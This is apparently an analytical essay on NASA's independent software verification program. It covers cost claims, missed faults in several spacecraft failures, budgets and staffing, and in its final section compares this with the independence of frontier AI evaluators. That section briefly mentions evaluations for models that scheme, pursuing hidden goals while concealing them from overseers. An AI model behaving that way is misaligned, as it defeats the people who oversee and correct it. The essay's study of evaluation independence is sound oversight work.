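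The committee found no cheaper substitute. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had offered to take over part of the work, but it planned only to check whether contractors followed their procedures, not to examine the software itself. It also lacked the staff, tools and experience to do more. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle's flight software.

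IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected that the evidence did not justify the verdict for their own parts of the work. IBM's internal checks found about 98% of errors before it first released a new version. Since 1981, only eight severity 1 errors had remained in the versions of its software that flew, and none had caused trouble in flight. The committee replied that it was judging the whole process. This was a fair answer, since some of the worst errors had appeared at the interfaces between different companies' software.

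NASA limited the committee to considering whether the Shuttle needed IV&V, not how well Intermetrics and its subcontractor were doing it. The committee found the two questions hard to separate, because the case for IV&V depended partly on what these companies could do. Its findings therefore support IV&V by experienced people who know the system, but don't show that any outside team would help.

### What is the work worth?

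NASA and its contractors have often tried to put a dollar value on IV&V. Most of their estimates assume that errors become more expensive to fix as a project goes on, so finding them early saves money. In a widely used set of figures from the software engineer Barry Boehm, an error that costs $1 to fix during the requirements stage costs $10 during detailed design, $20 during coding and $100 once the system is in operation.

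Neal and colleagues tested this idea on the 695 launch-day errors. In components for which the developer had produced a full set of requirements and design documents, the checkers found 88% of the errors before coding began. In components missing some or all of these documents, they found 25%. The study concluded that IV&V had reduced the system's overall cost.

The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The study shows that checkers find more errors early when they have something to read early, but because all the components had IV&V, it can't show when the developer would have found the same errors alone. The researchers acknowledged that they had no data on actual costs or on severity and that they took the savings from earlier studies. They also relied on people with a stake in the result. One of the four authors worked for Intermetrics, whose IV&V manager had written many of the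 error reports and decided which stage each belonged to.

The IV&V facility made a far larger claim in its 2006 report, which credited the program with saving NASA $1.6 billion in a single year. *Rocket science and big money*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, reconstructs the calculation. The program counted 2,239 serious issues and weighted each by the supposed extra cost of fixing it in operation. Each of the 794 requirements issues got a weight of 200, and issues from later stages got smaller weights. The weights added up to 186,505, an average of 83 per issue, which the program treated as its return on every dollar. Multiplying the $19 million it spent that year by 83 gives about $1.6 billion.

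But 83 is only the average of the weights the program assumed. It doesn't account for the cost of finding or fixing the issues. If the program had spent twice as much to find the same issues, this method would have doubled its claimed savings. The periods don't match either, because 490 of the requirements issues came from Shuttle work at some time between 1993 and 2006, while the $19 million covered one year.

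The result also assumes that without IV&V every issue would have survived until the system was in operation. By the essay's estimate, the ratio would have been less than 3 to 1 if the developers had caught each issue at the next stage. The true ratio could be anywhere between that and the original result. A 2008 NASA study estimated returns of between 1.5 and 12 to 1, but its team could find no agreed method for calculating them.

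Counting the most serious catches avoids having to price them, but it has its own weaknesses. In 2006, Jackson, then acting director, told SpaceNews that the facility's engineers had caught 248 flaws in six years that could have ended a mission. He also said that year that the program had supported 23 missions, which works out to more than ten such flaws per mission. Many of the flaws must have needed unusual conditions to do any harm, or would have come to light in later tests. Otherwise, almost no spacecraft could have survived without IV&V, yet NASA flew successful missions for decades before the program existed.

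Totals also depend on what people choose to count. The contract looks close to useless in GAO's 1991 figures, which show that NASA acted on six of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations, but indispensable in the National Research Council's count of 37 error reports, a third of them severity 1. The Council's count runs about a year later, but the main difference is that it includes only actual errors. It is also better evidence than the 2006 figures, because the committee could establish that the developers' own checks had missed these errors.

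Measuring what IV&V adds requires comparing similar projects with and without it. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried this by using IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and comparing them with two similar past projects. The laboratory reported in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* that IV&V had neither helped the development process nor improved the software.

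The laboratory measured things like productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance on only four projects, too few to reveal an effect on rare, catastrophic errors. The result is a good reason to doubt that IV&V pays for itself on ordinary software. It is much weaker evidence about crewed spacecraft, where preventing a single disaster could justify decades of checking.

Comparing NASA's current missions would not show whether IV&V works either. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* explains that the agency gives IV&V to the projects whose software is most likely to fail and would do the most damage if it did. Missions with IV&V could therefore have more software trouble than missions without it, even if the checking worked well. A fair test would mean withholding IV&V from some of NASA's most critical missions, but the agency's rules require those missions to have it.

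## What did NASA's independent teams miss, and why?

Some spacecraft destroyed by software errors had no independent checkers. NASA assigns IV&V to only some of its projects, and on those projects the analysts examine only part of the software. A failure counts against the analysts only if they examined the faulty part or chose to leave it out.

A fault can get past IV&V in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

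| What happened | What it reveals about the checkers | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| NASA never assigned the project for IV&V | Nothing | More money, or a firmer rule about which projects get IV&V |
| The checkers had the project, but the faulty part lay outside their scope | Whoever set the scope misjudged where the danger was | A wider scope, or a better ranking of risks |
| The checkers examined the faulty part and missed the fault | Their methods were too weak, or they shared the developers' assumptions | Better methods and separate tools |
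| The checkers reported the fault and the project did not act | They did their job | More authority, or access to someone who has it |

Two of these occurred in the Shuttle program. The rendezvous routine that nearly prevented Endeavour's satellite repair was out of scope because the program office had limited the detailed search to safety-critical functions. NASA also waived six severity 1 errors that its outside contractors had reported, although software caused neither of the Shuttle's fatal accidents.

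It is harder to tell whether IV&V teams missed the faults behind four later failures, because investigators usually explain the fault in detail but write much less about whether an IV&V team had reviewed anything related to it.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost two Mars missions about ten weeks apart in 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA center in California run by Caltech, managed both, and Lockheed Martin built both spacecraft. The first, Mars Climate Orbiter, was meant to study the planet's weather and relay signals from the second, Mars Polar Lander.

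The orbiter used flywheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pushed on its single, off-center solar array and tended to turn the spacecraft, so the wheels had to keep spinning faster to hold it steady. From time to time, the orbiter fired small thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, and navigators on Earth had to allow for this.

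According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the size of each push from data that the orbiter sent back. A written specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program produced pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds was recorded as 1. The navigation software read that as 1 newton-second, so it underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The software on the spacecraft did the same calculation in the correct units.

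Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter once a day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out, but they later dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The errors were also hard to see from Earth. Navigators tracked the orbiter by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows motion toward or away from Earth, but most of the thrust was at right angles to that direction.

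The last course correction, on September 15, 1999, was supposed to bring the orbiter within 226 kilometers of Mars at its closest. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers. About an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, the estimate was as low as 110. The orbiter could not survive below 80. NASA lost contact on September 23, and later calculations put the actual distance at 57 kilometers.

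Within days of the loss, NASA blamed its own checks and balances more than the original mistake, in a statement carried by SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. In November 1999, the investigation board wrote that it was "not clear" whether anyone had carried out IV&V on the ground software. The board's second report, published by NASA (2000) the following March, called that IV&V inadequate, which could mean that someone had done a little. But the board's evidence was that apparently nobody had run an end-to-end test. Developers normally run such tests themselves, so the board may have been using the term "IV&V" loosely.

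In 2000, Aviation Week's *NASA LACKS IV&V* reported a firmer conclusion from NASA's inspector general, who found that neither of the lost Mars missions had gone through IV&V, because money was tight. This fits the program's history. In *NASA Independent Verification and Validation Lessons Learned on the Mars Exploration Rover*, Ken Costello of the IV&V facility writes that the program expanded to more robotic missions in 2000, after both losses.

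NASA therefore most likely never assigned the orbiter to IV&V, but doing so might not have saved it. The project had not identified SM_FORCES, the ground program, as mission-critical. An IV&V team that accepted the project's view could have studied the flight software, which was correct, and ignored SM_FORCES. A team that made its own ranking might have done better, since it would only have had to ask what would happen if the navigators received wrong figures.

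The error was a plain failure of verification, and it would have been easy for analysts to find once they were looking at the program. The specification named the unit, so they could have exposed the error by checking a single result by hand.

The project's navigators noticed that something was wrong, but they pursued it by email and did not enter it in JPL's formal system for reporting anomalies. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators worked from emailed notices of each thruster firing. They began using the files in April 1999, after the formatting was fixed, and within about a week it was apparent that the figures for the thruster firings were too low. Only two people handled the orbiter's navigation, in an operations group that was flying three missions at once and had no mission assurance manager.

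The loss also partly resembled cases where people report a fault and nobody fixes it, although the navigators who raised this one were not independent checkers. An IV&V team would have had to send its findings to managers as well as engineers, so if it had shared the navigators' suspicion, the question would have been harder to lose in an email exchange.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander arrived on December 3, 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. To save money, the project had chosen not to transmit data during the descent, so investigators had no direct evidence of what happened. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found compelling evidence for one explanation but could not rule out six others.

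The likely fault began with the lander's three legs. Each had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and a signal from any one of them would shut down the engines. The shutdown had to be fast because, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines could tip the lander over if they ran for more than about 50 milliseconds after touchdown.

The legs unfolded much earlier, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. This movement could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. The software should have discarded the false signal but stored it instead. The software did not act on touchdown signals until the radar switched off, about 40 meters above the ground. It would then have found the stored signal and cut the engines.

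The engines were to slow the lander to 2.4 meters per second and hold that speed until touchdown, according to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, a page from the mission's website. Without them, the lander would have fallen the last 40 meters and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

Engineers already knew that the sensors produced these false signals. But NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans required a check that the software was immune to them. No one tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration, either. A separate assessment team, whose findings appear in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, reported that engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for the system test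 and did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

Unlike the orbiter's ground program, which broke a written rule, the lander's software had no rule to break on this point, so a reviewer who compared the code with the software requirements could have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault required validation, specifically asking whether the software would do anything it should not. NASA's IV&V teams routinely ask that question, but the inspector general found that they had not worked on this mission either.

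Other people did ask that question. After the orbiter's loss, JPL gathered more than 50 senior technical experts to look for anything that might endanger the lander. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a failure to its possible causes, and identified a premature touchdown signal as one possible cause. The experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, but the software did not behave as the company intended. Their final report was dated December 1, two days before the landing.

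These experts examined the right danger but missed the fault. They worked for a different organization from the programmers, had just seen one spacecraft lost, and had every reason to want to find problems. But they lacked technical independence on this point, because they relied on the developer's account of how the software behaved and had no evidence of their own. A test with a false signal, or a close reading of a small part of the code, would probably have revealed the fault.

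The project's earlier reviews had a similar weakness. Reviewers had raised most of the right technical concerns, but the project usually closed them based on Lockheed Martin's answers, without independent technical support. The manager responsible for the flight system chaired all the subsystem reviews. JPL had only about ten people overseeing the work, while many of the contractor's developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods and a few worked 80. JPL's investigators recommended that projects send each answer back to the person who had raised the concern. That person could object if the answer did not address the concern, but could not overrule the project.

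NASA's *Tailoring IV&V project selections* cites both Mars losses as failures that rigorous IV&V could have caught, in explaining why projects should not easily escape the requirement. The claim is plausible, but analysts would have had to do different things in each case. They would have needed to examine an area the project considered unimportant to save the orbiter, and to question a reassuring answer about a well-known danger to save the lander.

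The losses changed the program. The NASA IV&V Facility dates its more prominent role to July 2000, when NASA transferred it from the Ames Research Center to the Goddard Space Flight Center, which develops spacecraft. The two Mars Exploration Rovers, launched in 2003, were among the first interplanetary missions to have IV&V. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not made sure that every applicable project was even assessed for IV&V.

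### TDRS-K

The satellite TDRS-K, launched in January 2013, was one project that NASA considered for IV&V but could not afford to cover. It is one of the tracking and data relay satellites that keep NASA in continuous contact with its spacecraft in low Earth orbit.

In 2009, NASA identified the TDRS-K satellite's software as a candidate for IV&V, but there was not enough money to examine it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA also had no rule requiring the project to record the missing IV&V in a risk database, where managers elsewhere in the agency could have seen it.

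The project's managers responded to the gap by arranging additional verification and validation to increase their confidence in the software, although NASA's risk rules did not require it. This work was technically independent of the software's developer, but the inspector general concluded that it could not count as independent because it was not managerially or financially independent. The Shuttle's outside contractors had been in much the same position.

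The fault appeared after launch and involved a gyro, a sensor that helps a spacecraft work out which way it is pointing when it cannot use Earth's gravity or the direction of a star. Sensor readings contain noise, variations that do not correspond to any real movement, and software has to allow for it. TDRS-K's flight software malfunctioned and let gyro noise interfere with orbit operations, so the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit. Controllers fixed the problem by sending it a software change.

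The inspector general said it was not certain that IV&V would have found and corrected the TDRS-K problem before launch. But auditors confirmed that the program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk software capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro. The case for IV&V is stronger here than for Mars Climate Orbiter, because the program's own priorities on TDRS-K pointed toward the part that failed, while analysts might never have reached the orbiter's ground program.

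The analysts could still have missed the fault when they examined the software. The inspector general describes the effect of the noise but not the programming mistake that caused it, and several mistakes could have had the same effect. If the requirements specified how much noise the software had to tolerate and the code did not meet them, an analyst comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing. If the requirements did not mention noise, the analyst would have had to ask how the software would respond to a poor signal, as NASA's method encourages. But if the gyro was noisier in space than ground measurements had shown, an independent team working from the same measurements would probably have approved the software too.

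The audit does not record whether the project's own checkers looked at the gyro software. If they did not, a team free to set its own scope might have. If they looked and found nothing, their managerial and financial ties may have had little to do with it, because they had the kind of independence most directly useful for spotting a technical error. An IV&V team with similar tools could then have missed the error too.

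NASA skipped a check that it had reason to think was needed, on a capability that its own specialists considered risky, and a fault in that capability then reached orbit. This is a good argument for paying for the check, but it does not show that the substitute failed because the project controlled it.

The project also did not record the fault in its risk database. The inspector general pointed out that later projects with new kinds of gyro could have used that information when deciding whether they needed IV&V. In September 2013, eight months after the launch, NASA's IV&V advisers had more qualifying projects than the budget could cover. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was one of four projects that did not receive IV&V.

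After the 2014 audit, NASA agreed that a project receiving a waiver from IV&V would have to assess and document the risk. The next manager who considers doing without IV&V can then see what happened last time, although documenting a risk does not remove it.

### Starliner

Boeing built its Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital test flight launched without a crew on December 20, 2019. The capsule set its mission clock by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket, but it did so too early, before the final stage of the countdown, so the clock was wrong by about 11 hours.

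The clock determined what the capsule did next. After it separated from the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines on time to reach the planned orbit. Instead it used its small thrusters heavily to hold a precise orientation, as it would have done at a different point in the mission. By the time controllers had put it into a stable orbit, it had used too much propellant to reach the station.

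While the capsule was in orbit, engineers searched for other mistakes and found one in the software for the service module, the section that the capsule discards before returning to Earth. After separation, the module's thrusters could have fired in the wrong pattern and pushed it back into the capsule. Boeing corrected the software before the capsule landed on December 22. Boeing later acknowledged that it had tested the mission in separate segments, and that a longer continuous test would have exposed the clock error.

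These facts explain how Boeing missed the faults, but they don't show whether an IV&V team also missed them. NASA's own program performs IV&V for most of the agency's missions. In some cases, according to NASA's handbook entry *IV&V Surveillance*, the company building the system may choose a third party to do it instead. The third party then works under contract to the company, and a small NASA team oversees the arrangement. The NASA team attends meetings, reads the plans and checks that findings reach the right people, but does not normally analyze the software.

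Classifying Starliner as one of the four kinds of miss requires evidence about who examined its clock and service module software, and how closely. If nobody outside Boeing did, the remedy is to widen the scope of independent review. If an outside team examined both and approved them, its methods failed. If that team worked under contract to Boeing, its financial independence would also be in question. Without that evidence, it would be unfair to count the flight as a failure of NASA's IV&V program or to use it as proof that the program would have done better.

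### Where more independence would have helped

Mars Polar Lander is the best argument for more independence, specifically technical independence. JPL's experts were already organizationally separate from the programmers, but they needed the time to inspect or test the software themselves. A separate budget or a different manager would have made little difference if they had still accepted the developer's description.

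Endeavour's rendezvous routine is the better case for managerial and financial independence, because there the program office, not the checkers, cut the search short.

Mars Climate Orbiter's verification most needed a wider scope. Independence would have helped if it had led someone to question the project's list of mission-critical software, but an independent team could have made the same mistake as the project. For Starliner, the clearest need was a better method: a continuous test of the mission, which Boeing could have run without outside help.

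The main problem with IV&V on TDRS-K was a lack of money. NASA's IV&V program had a budget separate from the projects', but it was too small. When it ran out, the project arranged its own checks, which were no longer managerially or financially independent.

None of these cases does much to support giving IV&V teams the power to stop a launch. No IV&V team worked on either of the lost Mars missions or on TDRS-K, so managers had no IV&V warning to overrule. The orbiter's navigators did have doubts, but they needed a reliable way to raise them with someone senior. The Shuttle waivers are better evidence for giving IV&V teams that power, though some of the waivers may have been reasonable.

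There is much less evidence about faults that NASA's own analysts examined and missed. The agency acknowledges that serious problems in Shuttle and space station software were found well into operations, even though some of its best engineers had worked on both. Earlier rounds of IV&V may have missed some of those problems. But neither they nor the overlooked requirements that led NASA to change its procedure in 2021 provide a specific example of a fault that an IV&V team studied and approved before it caused a failure. Such examples would be the most useful for judging the program's methods and how often separate teams make the same mistake.

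## How independent has NASA's program been in practice?

NASA's IV&V teams are well protected from the projects they check, but much less so from the rest of the agency. A project manager can't normally take their money or dismiss their director. But NASA's mission directorates help decide which projects get IV&V, and the agency's leaders and Congress set the total IV&V budget.

The program comes closest to its own standard on technical independence. Its analysts did not write the software, and they have built some of their own tools, such as the Artemis simulator. The inspector general's 2003 notice of an audit of the program, carried by SpaceNews, described the Fairmont facility as "technically independent" but did not mention managerial or financial independence, where the program has had most of its trouble.

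### Who chooses the projects

In the early 2000s, NASA policy required the IV&V facility to be closely involved when project managers decided how much IV&V their software needed. But according to SpaceRef's summary of the 2003 audit, NASA never gave the facility a complete list of projects. Staff tried to compile one by contacting NASA's centers and looking through mission websites, but their list was still incomplete and inaccurate.

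The gap was bigger at JPL. More than three years after JPL lost two Mars missions, its contract with NASA still did not include the IV&V policy, and its own rules did not require managers to assess whether their software needed IV&V. NASA told the auditors that changing the existing contract would not be prudent or cost-effective, but it added the requirement to the next contract, which took effect in October 2003.

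The auditors also found that nobody had assessed whether a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station needed IV&V. After the auditors raised this, the IV&V facility told the project manager to do an assessment, and the project's officials concluded that the project needed it. They reached the right answer, but the system relied on managers to assess their own projects, and this manager had not done so before the audit.

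NASA agreed with the intent of the audit's recommendations and chose its own remedies. By 2014, its chief engineer was collecting a list of software from every NASA location and picking out the projects where failure was most likely and would have the worst consequences. An IV&V Board of Advisors then recommended which of these to fund, and the chief of safety and mission assurance decided. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that year that NASA was identifying and selecting projects appropriately, although its auditors did not verify the data in the software list.

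The safety chief also chairs the board. Its other members are the chief engineer, the chief information officer, the directors of the IV&V program and of Goddard Space Flight Center, and a representative of each mission directorate. The people responsible for NASA's missions and the head of a center that develops spacecraft therefore help decide which missions the IV&V teams will examine.

The directorates' seats on the board could bias its advice in either direction. A directorate might want to keep an awkward project away from the analysts. But because the central budget normally pays for IV&V, it might instead want as much as possible for its own projects, at the expense of another directorate's. The board only advises, and the auditors reported no case of a directorate using its seat to shield a project. Still, the directorates influence waivers through the board, and they control additions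 to the mandatory list.

The usual definition of managerial independence mostly does not cover this problem. Under that definition, checkers can choose which parts of a system to examine, but only once someone has assigned them the system.

### Who controls the director

On December 23, 2009, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, visited Fairmont unexpectedly and immediately removed Butch Caffall as the facility's director, according to NASA Watch's blog post *Sudden Management Change at IV&V* (2009). An internal memo said that Caffall would work on technical issues at NASA headquarters.

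An unnamed IV&V engineer told the blog that the decision ended a four-year effort to build the program's own models of spacecraft designs and use them in its analysis. The engineer considered the effort a costly research project that took time away from finding faults. The models were also not fully independent, because the analysts built them from the projects' documents.

If the engineer was right, the dispute was about methods and value for money, not about a finding that had embarrassed a mission, but this is only one anonymous account. The safety chief, an official outside the missions, removed the director. Because the safety chief can dismiss a director in a day, directors have good reason to keep the safety chief happy and much less reason to please a project manager.

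### A separate budget that was too small

For fiscal year 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed IV&V. The president proposed $31.3 million for the program, enough for nine of the projects. Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more, including the OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission and the InSight Mars lander. One of the 13 funded projects, the TESS space telescope, received only a study of how much IV&V it should have.

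The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it, as the managers of the TDRS-K satellite had done earlier. NASA let such projects obtain a waiver, but its rules did not explicitly require anyone to record why the agency had accepted the risk. The safety chief now decides on waivers and also oversees the IV&V program. He or she may have to excuse a project whose software still needs checking because the program can't afford to check it.

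NASA had already judged that all 17 projects needed IV&V, but whether nine or 13 of them got it depended on how much money Congress added, not on any change in the software. Any budget has a limit, so it is hard to fault NASA for ranking the projects. The funded ones included the space station, the Orion crew capsule, the Space Launch System rocket and the James Webb telescope. The four left out were three Earth-observing satellites and a relay satellite, none of them crewed.

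Some of the shortage was avoidable. About a third of the $37.5 million the program spent in fiscal 2013, or $12.3 million, went to facilities and program operations. This included necessary costs, such as the salaries of NASA's own staff, but also the upkeep of a building that NASA did not own.

NASA had paid for most of the Fairmont building with its grant to West Virginia University. Under the grant, a university affiliate, the West Virginia University Research Corporation, would own the building and pay to run it. In June 1993, a university official wrote to Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, both of West Virginia, asking for help getting NASA to cover those costs. The inspector general could not find out what either did, but the following month NASA agreed to pay. It paid $82.8 million over the next 20 years, although it had no legal obligation to. In 2010, it spent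 $993,000 to replace the roof.

By 2014, the program had 47 people working in that building, which had cost NASA $3.41 million to run the year before. About 144 contractors worked in a rented building next door, where the lease cost $556,128. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by moving its civil servants out.

The savings might have paid for one more project a year, not all four, because the extra money from Congress worked out at about $2 million per project. The option with the largest estimated saving was to move to Goddard, which would have put the civil servants inside a center that develops spacecraft. The auditors calculated the cost of the move but did not discuss how it might affect the program's independence. By their figures, higher pay at Goddard could have added up to $2.3 million, enough to make moving next door cheaper.

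### The proposed cut for 2026

In 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut IV&V's funding by more than two-thirds. Beard's article in West Virginia's *Dominion Post*, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, lists the figures for each NASA account that contributes to the program.

| NASA account | Fiscal 2024 | Proposed for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | $39.2 million | $9.9 million |
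| Exploration | $3.3 million | $2.0 million |
| Space Operations | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Science | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Total | $43.3 million | $13.8 million |

The first account pays for agency-wide services, while the other three pay for missions. The mission accounts provided about 9% of IV&V's money in 2024 but would have provided about 28% under the proposal. NASA also planned to adjust the amounts together with the mission directorates. The cut would have left the program smaller and more dependent on the parts of NASA whose work it checks.

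The request would have increased NASA's spending on sending people to the Moon and greatly reduced its spending on independent checks. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) cuts the agency's total budget by 24% from its 2024 level but raises the Exploration account, which includes the Artemis spacecraft, by 9%. It cuts the budget line that contains most of IV&V's money from $196.1 million to $69.6 million and keeps it there until 2030.

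NASA said it wanted to consolidate its technical oversight and would concentrate the remaining IV&V work on missions to the Moon and Mars. When asked how the cut would affect staff and their work, NASA said only that the money would help sustain IV&V "at lower cost", Beard reported in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*. Concentrating on crewed missions is a defensible use of a small budget, but many of the robotic missions that currently qualify for IV&V would probably have lost it or had to pay for it themselves.

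The White House and NASA's leaders proposed shrinking the whole IV&V program, a cut that no project under review could have made. IV&V's separate budget protected it from project managers who were short of money, a protection the Shuttle's outside checkers had lacked, but did not prevent proposals from higher up. Financial independence, as NASA defines it, covers only the danger from project managers. NASA also calls for sufficient funding but gives the checkers no way to obtain it.

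The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the proposed reduction to the program in *Senate Report 119-44*, from July 2025, citing the expected growth in human spaceflight. In the explanatory statement for its *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* act, Congress told NASA to follow the report's instructions unless the act or the statement said otherwise. The Senate passed the act by 82 votes to 15, and President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

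Congress rejected the cut, but the Senate committee did not say how much IV&V should get. In 2014, by contrast, Congress set a minimum of $39.1 million. NASA fills in such details in a spending plan, but *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing document, reports that NASA had not released one by April 20, 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year.

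A proposed cut can also do damage before Congress votes on it. House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Implementation of FY26 PBR* (2026) describes NASA canceling an electric aircraft project on the day the full budget request came out, because the request gave the project no money. The account comes from the administration's political opponents and concerns the wider agency, not IV&V. But IV&V analysts in Fairmont who read that the program might lose two-thirds of its budget had reason to look for other jobs.

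Budget pressure returned within months. The fiscal 2027 budget request, published on April 3, 2026, asked for $18.8 billion for NASA as a whole, 23% less than Congress had provided for 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would instead give the agency $24.4 billion, about the same as in 2026, according to NASA Watch's *NASA FY 2027 Budget Rodeo*.

Politics has protected IV&V as well as threatened it. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia said through a spokeswoman that she would oppose any cuts affecting the facility's workforce or mission, and Representative Riley Moore promised to use his seat on the House Appropriations Committee to defend it. According to the Office of Senator Capito's *Photos* (2026), Capito toured the building in March 2026 with NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who conveyed the agency's strong commitment to the facility's staff. The engineer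 who spoke to NASA Watch in 2009 acknowledged that the program owed its existence to politicians who wanted technology jobs in the state.

This kind of support has little to do with whether IV&V finds errors. It helped save the program's funding in 2026, but similar local interests may have helped commit NASA to an expensive building in 1993. A program that spends public money can't and shouldn't be independent of Congress. But Congress can openly set a budget that NASA can't quietly reduce, and the 2014 minimum came closer to that than the 2026 instruction did.

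### From contractors to civil servants

Most people who do NASA's IV&V have not been NASA employees. In May 2014, the program had 224 contractors, 44 civil servants and five university staff. That began to change in February 2026, when Isaacman issued a directive to bring essential technical work back into the agency. In the directive, quoted in NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive*, NASA said its dependence on outside companies had eroded its abilities and increased risk.

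Goddard chose to carry out its part of the plan first at the IV&V facility. In a May 5 message published in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), Goddard's acting director told staff that the center would advertise jobs there and fill them through a faster hiring process. By August, NASA had hired 51 people at the facility, more than its total civil service staff there in 2014. One of them, Fletcher Newell, had worked there as a contractor since early 2025 and had identified more than 70 issues in two spacecraft projects, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026).

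The change could strengthen technical independence, because analysts who don't have to leave when a contract ends can stay for years and learn the systems. It also removes one possible conflict of interest, since a contractor may hope to win other work from the people whose software it checks.

But civil servants work for the acquirer, so even under the National Research Council's looser definition, their independence depends on how separate they are from development. The new analysts' jobs are at a facility that belongs to Goddard, which builds some of the spacecraft. So the safety chief's control over the program's work matters more than it did when most analysts worked for outside companies.

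Civil service jobs are not necessarily safer either. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, after the administration ordered cuts to the federal workforce. GAO reported that the losses had affected 25 of the 36 projects it reviewed.

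## How independent are today's evaluators of frontier AI?

A NASA project manager can't normally cut an IV&V team's budget or keep the team off a mission that the agency's rules cover. Companies that build frontier models have much more power over their evaluators. As of late 2026, a developer usually decides whether an outside test takes place and what the testers can see, and sometimes decides whether anyone else can read the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside assessment of AI companies, describes evaluators as dependent on "company goodwill".

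Four groups test frontier AI: developers' own staff, firms that developers pay, nonprofits funded by donations, and government institutes. The terms can differ a lot even between two evaluations by the same organization, so it makes more sense to judge the independence of each evaluation than that of the organization.

### How much of the testing comes from outside

A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traced every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card.

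The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' model cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The rest of their funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

A count of evaluations doesn't measure how much each one mattered, since it can include both a short automated benchmark and weeks of expert testing. Developers also write the system cards, so any outside test they left out is missing from the data. The researchers acknowledge that they could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed.

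Relying on a few funders is a separate problem from being funded by the developer. NASA's IV&V program had its own budget, but this gave it no protection when the White House proposed cutting that budget. Evaluators who depend on the same few donors run a similar risk, and may also come to share their donors' views about which dangers deserve attention.

### Developers' own staff

When a developer tests its own model, it pays the testers, grants them access, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because an outside organization later examined that assessment in detail.

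Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

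METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

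METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It based its own view largely on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research.

The survey's designers expected a particular answer, and their wording made that answer easier to give. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The National Research Council had the same worry about the Shuttle's developers.

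### Firms that developers pay

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals while hiding this from the people in charge. In January 2026 it left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, though it is sometimes grouped with the nonprofits. Apollo Research (2026) announced the change and said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work.

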